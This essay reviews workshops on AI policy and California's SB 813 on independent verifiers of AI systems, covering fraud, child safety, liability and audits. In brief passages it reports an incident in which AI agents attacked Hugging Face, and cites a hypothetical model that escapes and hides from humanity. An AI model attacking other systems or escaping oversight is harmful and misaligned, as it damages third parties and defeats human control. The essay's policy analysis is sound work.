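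Participants in the 2026 exercise about AI replacing every job by 2030 came with ideas about unemployment insurance, retraining and a universal basic income (regular payments to everyone), but by the end they were asking what human participation in the economy is for.

The usual programs seemed inadequate because unemployment insurance is designed for people who will soon find new work, and retraining helps only if AI doesn't learn the new skill before the worker does. American employers also fund unemployment insurance through taxes on wages, so its funding would shrink as jobs disappeared. Fathom recommended safety nets that grow as technology advances, so that people don't have to agree on a timetable first. One example would be benefits that automatically last longer when unemployment rises. These would work well for a moderate shock, but in the scenario itself the government would need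 another source of revenue.

The organizers assumed such a world at the start, so the exercise is not evidence that it is coming. Even if AI could do every job by 2030, employers might take much longer to replace workers with it, and people might prefer a human teacher or priest.

In other sessions, faith leaders, educators and healthcare providers also asked whether AI helps people to flourish. Fathom concluded that developers should measure its effects on agency, creativity, relationships and meaning. But companies could learn to design for a "meaning" score, as they did for time spent on feeds. Time spent on a site may once have looked like a fair measure of how much people valued it, until companies began designing to increase it.

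People also do not always want what such a measure would reward. In the 2025 session on the arts, one panelist described artists' fear that machines would replace them, and the discussion turned to what would happen if 10 million AI songs reached Spotify every day. When someone finally asked the two panelists whether to "augment or automate", both chose automate. Fathom does not give their reasons, and they may have been predicting automation rather than recommending it.

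### Fraud and children's safety

At the first meeting, a panelist who spoke about Visa's defenses described an employee who sent out $25 million after a video call with deepfakes, or realistic AI imitations, of six company executives. The panelist thought AI was mostly making familiar schemes more convincing rather than creating new ones.

Participants in the 2026 fraud workshop discussed the same problem and reached a conclusion that is hard to reconcile with the faith in education. They thought that knowing about scams no longer protects people when a caller can convincingly imitate the voice of someone they love. One said there is now "a scam for everybody". Fathom reports that AI-powered fraud already costs Americans hundreds of billions of dollars, but gives no source. Such a total depends heavily on assumptions about how much fraud goes unreported and how much is due to AI.

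The group proposed three kinds of protection that don't rely on the victim's alertness:

- new systems for verifying identity
- sharing of data between sectors, so that, for instance, a bank could learn what a phone company knows about a suspicious number
- intervention at high-risk moments, such as a delay before a large transfer to a new account

A speaker in 2025 had already proposed a voluntary digital ID, kept on a phone like a driver's license, with a federal agency deciding which phones were secure enough. The ID could have exposed the six false executives if the company had required it on calls. It would help less with a panicked call from a supposed grandchild, because few people would ask a grandchild for identification. A delay at the bank could still stop the payment, and would be worthwhile even though it would annoy many honest customers.

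The children's safety workshop designed an independent rating body that would be inclusive and apolitical and would have access to companies' proprietary data. Without that access, raters would know only what companies chose to publish and what they could find by trying the product themselves.

Yet participants judged that their own design was not enough, because the most dangerous conversations would be ones that no rating system anticipates and no regulator sees in time. A rater can watch all of a film in advance, but a chatbot gives each child a different conversation, often in private and over many months, and the company may change the model after the rating. Raters could check whether a product discusses self-harm when a tester raises it, but not what it will say to a lonely 13-year-old who has confided in it for months.

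Ratings would still help parents avoid the worst products and give companies a reason to improve. Fathom wants governments to treat child safety and fraud as immediate priorities, since both political parties care about them. It accepts that governance alone cannot protect children from conversations nobody foresees, but does not say what else would. Access to conversation logs might let the rating body notice a danger soon after it appeared, but parents would have to let strangers read what their children tell a chatbot.

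## From arguments about liability to independent verification organizations

The threat of lawsuits, like ratings, can make AI companies more careful. Participants in the 2025 workshop "Is the Law Ready for AI?" spent much of their time on lawsuits and mostly decided that the law was not ready, and Gleeson agreed.

### Who should pay when AI causes harm

Some participants had already run into the question at work. Fathom's notes include a complaint about AI models that evaluate contracts. Over six to eight months, users had found that the models gave everyone the same advice on matters such as executive pay and indemnity clauses, which settle who pays if something goes wrong. US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict trade, but the models could lead competitors to matching terms without any agreement between them. If this still counted as collusion, the blame could fall on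 the companies that used the models or on the developers that built them.

One participant wanted to hold users responsible by default and developers only in specific cases. The participant argued that companies with "substantial skin in the game" would want to test the tools they bought, and that their demand would support a large industry of evaluators. Someone from healthcare replied that companies would stop using AI instead: "We're lawyers; we don't know how to evaluate AI systems." Another participant saw no difference between AI and any other software a company buys.

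The objection from healthcare is a good one, because a buyer can't guard against faults it can't find. But developers also often can't see how people use the products their customers build on their models. Someone suggested settling liability by contract, as airlines do with engine makers, and someone else mentioned the principle that whoever can most easily prevent a harm should pay for it. That principle is easier to apply to engines, because airlines and manufacturers largely know which of them can prevent which failure. With AI, an outside tester could make the judgment that a hospital's own lawyers can't. This is probably the workshop's best argument for independent verification, although nobody in the notes puts it quite that way.

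### Why tort law seemed a poor fit

Participants complained that tort law, which makes people compensate those they harm, was both too weak and too strong for AI. It seemed weak because lawsuits are slow and companies do not change their behavior as soon as someone sues. Its doctrines grew out of nineteenth-century railroad cases. Product liability assumes that every customer gets the same product, but an AI model may give each one something different. One participant thought tort law couldn't "even handle social media".

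Liability seemed too strong because a single state judge might ban a model from a whole area of use. Participants also imagined settlements of $100 million to $5 billion, enough of which could bankrupt the industry. A remote and unpredictable threat of liability may give a company little guidance on how careful to be today and still ruin it later. Someone suggested that states pass laws specifying in advance who is liable for which harms. Another participant said the risk of bankruptcy gave companies a reason to prevent the harm.

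Fathom reports in its summary of the whole meeting that several workshop groups favored "strong liability" for systems that fail to work as intended and cause harm. The first bill that Fathom sponsored, however, would have greatly weakened liability for certified products.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Apparently, most participants wanted requirements on developers before any harm occurred, and they had extreme cases in mind. One observed that it is illegal to attack Middleburg but not to build a machine that automates attacks on computer infrastructure. Another thought it should be illegal to release a model that improves itself, escapes and hides from humanity. One opponent objected that the number of possible market failures is "theoretically infinite", and that a rule against an imagined harm could cause real harm.

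Both sides could learn from banking, which came up as an example to follow. Banks must tell regulators in detail how their models work before using them, but it took several financial crises to establish that requirement. Waiting to write rules gives lawmakers better evidence, and may be worthwhile for harms that money can repair. But it is a bad plan for a disaster that leaves no chance to write a better rule afterwards.

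Those who wanted early rules still had to decide what to regulate. One participant proposed regulating uses of AI and not the models themselves. Another thought policymakers would then micromanage today's uses and tie the rules to current capabilities. Another concern was that large companies could afford to comply but small ones could not. One answer was to apply the rules only to the frontier labs, since their models add the most risk.

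### A watchdog outside government

This left open who would write and enforce the rules. One participant said, "In this political climate you cannot stand up a new regulator, period." Others doubted that government could keep up with AI, though someone replied that government's slowness is partly a protection, because due process takes time.

As a way around the problem, participants discussed a body modeled on FINRA, the brokerage regulator. It would sit partly outside government and warn companies when they were "edging toward dangerous territory". Companies would have a reason to cooperate, since policing themselves might spare them harsher laws. AI already had industry groups such as the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum, but one participant wanted something with "more teeth". Another insisted that joining the new body would have to help a company grow in its market.

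Gleeson noted that FINRA had 4,200 employees and a budget of $1.4 billion in 2023, and fined its members $85.5 million for harming customers. He imagined an AI equivalent that would study anonymized conversations with chatbots, investigate complaints and spend its fines on research or public education. Its staff would include psychologists and ethicists as well as computer scientists. He writes that the comparison occurred to him while he was listening, so his post only partly confirms that the group discussed it.

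FINRA has authority partly because brokerage firms generally have to join it to deal with the public, and because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI body that companies could ignore would be more like the existing industry groups than like FINRA.

### How an IVO would work

An independent verification organization, or IVO, is a private expert body that a government designates to check AI systems. The idea is one of a group of proposals called regulatory markets, in which government sets the results it wants and licenses competing private bodies to see that companies achieve them. Many IVOs could operate at once, whereas a single private organization, FINRA, oversees US brokerage firms.

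Suppose a company makes software that drives taxis. Under the model in the early versions of California's Senate Bill 813, the process would go roughly like this:

1. **Standard.** The state requires an acceptable level of risk. A would-be verifier proposes ways to measure whether driving software meets it.
2. **Designation.** The verifier submits its plan to the state, which examines its staff, its methods and its independence from the AI industry. If satisfied, the state designates it.
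3. **Testing.** The software company gives the verifier access to its product and its safety records. The verifier tests the software and checks how the company deals with risks before and after release.
4. **Certificate.** The verifier certifies the software for a limited period. A large enough update requires a new certificate.
5. **Incentive.** Taxi operators, passengers and government buyers may prefer certified software, and the certificate helps the developer if someone sues.
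6. **Loss of approval.** The verifier withdraws the certificate if the software no longer meets the standard. The state can end the verifier's designation if it misled officials, ignored its own plan or lost its independence.

The verifier can update its tests faster than a legislature can rewrite a law, which answers the worry raised at the workshop that rules go out of date. But the state must still be able to tell a good verifier from a bad one, and this takes some of the expertise that participants thought government lacked.

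### Whether the workshops launched the model

Fathom credits the 2025 conversations with "launching and advancing" the IVO model, and the timing is consistent with that. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, Senate Bill 813 was introduced on 21 February 2025, the month after the meeting, and its author first amended it on 26 March. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the March version, names Fathom as the bill's sponsor, the term California uses for an outside group that proposes or promotes a bill. On 16 April, Freedman was due to discuss the bill and "Private AI Governance" at CSIS.

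The March version calls the verifiers "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". One participant in the law workshop had said that polling showed support for "a multistakeholder approach", and another had suggested that private governance could make sense for AI. Guests elsewhere at the meeting wanted third-party testing and certification, and a panelist on regulated industries proposed self-regulation overseen by government. Most parts of the model were therefore discussed in Middleburg.

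The terms "IVO" and "independent verification organization" do not appear in Fathom's summary of the 2025 meeting, its session notes or its notes on the law workshop. This proves little, because Fathom's own bill used another name two months later. A more important omission is the central mechanism, in which the state designates several private bodies and companies choose among them. Participants in the market-failures workshop made specific suggestions to Fathom for 2025 and 2026, including innovation showcases, leadership roundtables and summits. They also wanted it to promote better "structural incentives", a phrase broad enough to include verification and many other things.

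The mechanism is also older than the workshops. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets for AI in 2019. Both attended the first meeting and could have explained the idea to other guests there. Fathom acknowledges part of this history by saying that work by Hadfield, Dean Ball and "other Ashby alumni" inspired the model, but calling them alumni makes the work sound like a product of the event. Ball is also a Fathom fellow, so his support for the model comes partly from inside the organization.

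Fathom may also have come to the workshops with the question already in mind. In the 2025 session on Washington policy, the panel was asked what the alternatives were, given that the public wants a structure around AI but does not trust government to implement it. This echoed Fathom's 2024 poll. One panelist suggested relying on NIST, the federal standards agency, which already had a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

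In its report on the 2026 meeting, Fathom calls for "independent verification infrastructure" and recommends IVOs. By then it had been promoting the bill for about a year. The recommendation is Fathom's own, so it shows that Fathom uses the workshops to advance the IVO model, but not how many guests agreed with it.

"Advancing" is therefore a fair description of what Fathom did, and the workshops probably helped by bringing scholars, companies and officials together. "Launching" is an overstatement unless it refers to the start of Fathom's campaign. Guests may have informally agreed on a bill at the workshops, but there is no public account of this.

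Fathom, which reported the guests' views, had another interest in the result because it hoped to do the work that its bill would create. It told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify as verifiers. Opponents wondered whether any other organization in the country could. Fathom takes no corporate donations, but a verifier's fees would probably come from the companies it checks. None of this makes the idea a bad one.

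### How California changed the bill

The most disputed part of the first draft would have made a certificate a complete defense against lawsuits over injury or property damage, except for claims of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified driving software for its fleet, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't hold either the company or the developer liable. The committee expected such a rule to discourage companies from looking for dangers, since ignorance would help them in court.

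Supporters of the protection could answer that companies need a reason to submit to outside testing, and that clear rules are better than the unpredictable lawsuits that worried participants in the law workshop. These arguments justify some benefit for careful companies, but not protection for a company that knows its cars are unsafe. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company followed good standards.

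In April 2025, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. An injured person could overcome the presumption with evidence. By January 2026, the bill had adopted the term IVO, and the main provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer included any protection in court. In that analysis, TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

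A later version of the bill gave the state a larger role. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a new state commission would write minimum standards for legal compliance and more demanding ones for safety. Amendments on 24 August removed both the commission and the instruction to write those standards, according to BSA, a software trade association. BSA welcomed this but still thought a state framework premature. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that Fathom remained the sponsor when the legislature passed the bill on 30 August.

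Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. Companies do not have to use an IVO. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do much the same.

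The maker of the taxi software could still hire an IVO and show the results to customers or a jury. But the law creates no safety certificate, and the state will not endorse the software. McNerney had removed the bill's most dangerous incentive, but also much of a company's reason to volunteer for verification.

### What other laws do

Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405. It creates a registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from conducting audits needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* orders a study, and the commission may conclude that an IVO framework is not feasible. Illinois went further in July 2026 by making audits compulsory for major frontier developers, according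 to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

| Law | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, Chapter 426 | Orders a study of IVOs, due by 1 November 2026 | Whether to license any; that would take another law |
| California, SB 813 | Has the state set criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028 | Whether companies will choose to use them |
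| California, AB 1405 | Creates a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 | Which companies need an audit; other laws decide that |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year | How to check smaller developers |

None of these is yet a working system of competing, state-designated verifiers. Illinois's law comes closest to what most participants in the 2025 law workshop wanted, because it puts a duty on the developers of the most capable models before anything goes wrong.

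### Lenient verifiers and voluntary rules

In the podcast that Frazier and colleagues recorded at the 2026 meeting, Hadfield and Freedman discussed regulatory markets and the main criticisms of them. One criticism is that verifiers will compete to be lenient. If two IVOs offer to test the taxi software, the developer has a reason to hire the one more likely to pass it.

Supporters reply that a verifier needs a good reputation to stay in business. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares verification to accounting and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its losses. The example also supports the critics, since the fear of collapse did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's books.

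SB 813 provides better protection than reputation does. An IVO may charge market rates but can't accept payment that depends on the result, and the state can suspend it for conflicts of interest. These rules prevent a company from buying a good result outright. They do less to stop a verifier from being lenient because it hopes the client will return next year. To address that, the state would need to set a minimum standard or retest some products itself, but legislators removed the plan for state-written standards in August.

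A verifier can depend on a company for more than money. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as those in the attack, according to an article reproduced in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission, systems and credits may be reluctant to offend it. California's agency will have to decide how much of this help an IVO may accept.

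The other main criticism is that voluntary rules are too weak for catastrophic risks. A careful company may volunteer for testing to win customers, but a reckless one can decline, and a single reckless developer could cause a disaster. The promise of help in court does little to prevent this, for the same reason that insurance does little to prevent extinction.

The best reply is to use IVOs for compulsory audits. A state that followed Illinois could require audits for the most dangerous models and leave them optional for the rest, which would also spare small companies most of the cost. Voluntary audits in the meantime could give verifiers practice and show the state which methods are useful.

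Compulsory audits would still depend on tests that measure the right thing. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the digital rights group CDT says that building evaluations that do this reliably is "notoriously difficult" and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Engineers can count how often a taxi crashes, but nobody has a comparable count for a model that might help someone build a bioweapon. A verifier could therefore be honest, independent and well paid, and still approve a dangerous system.
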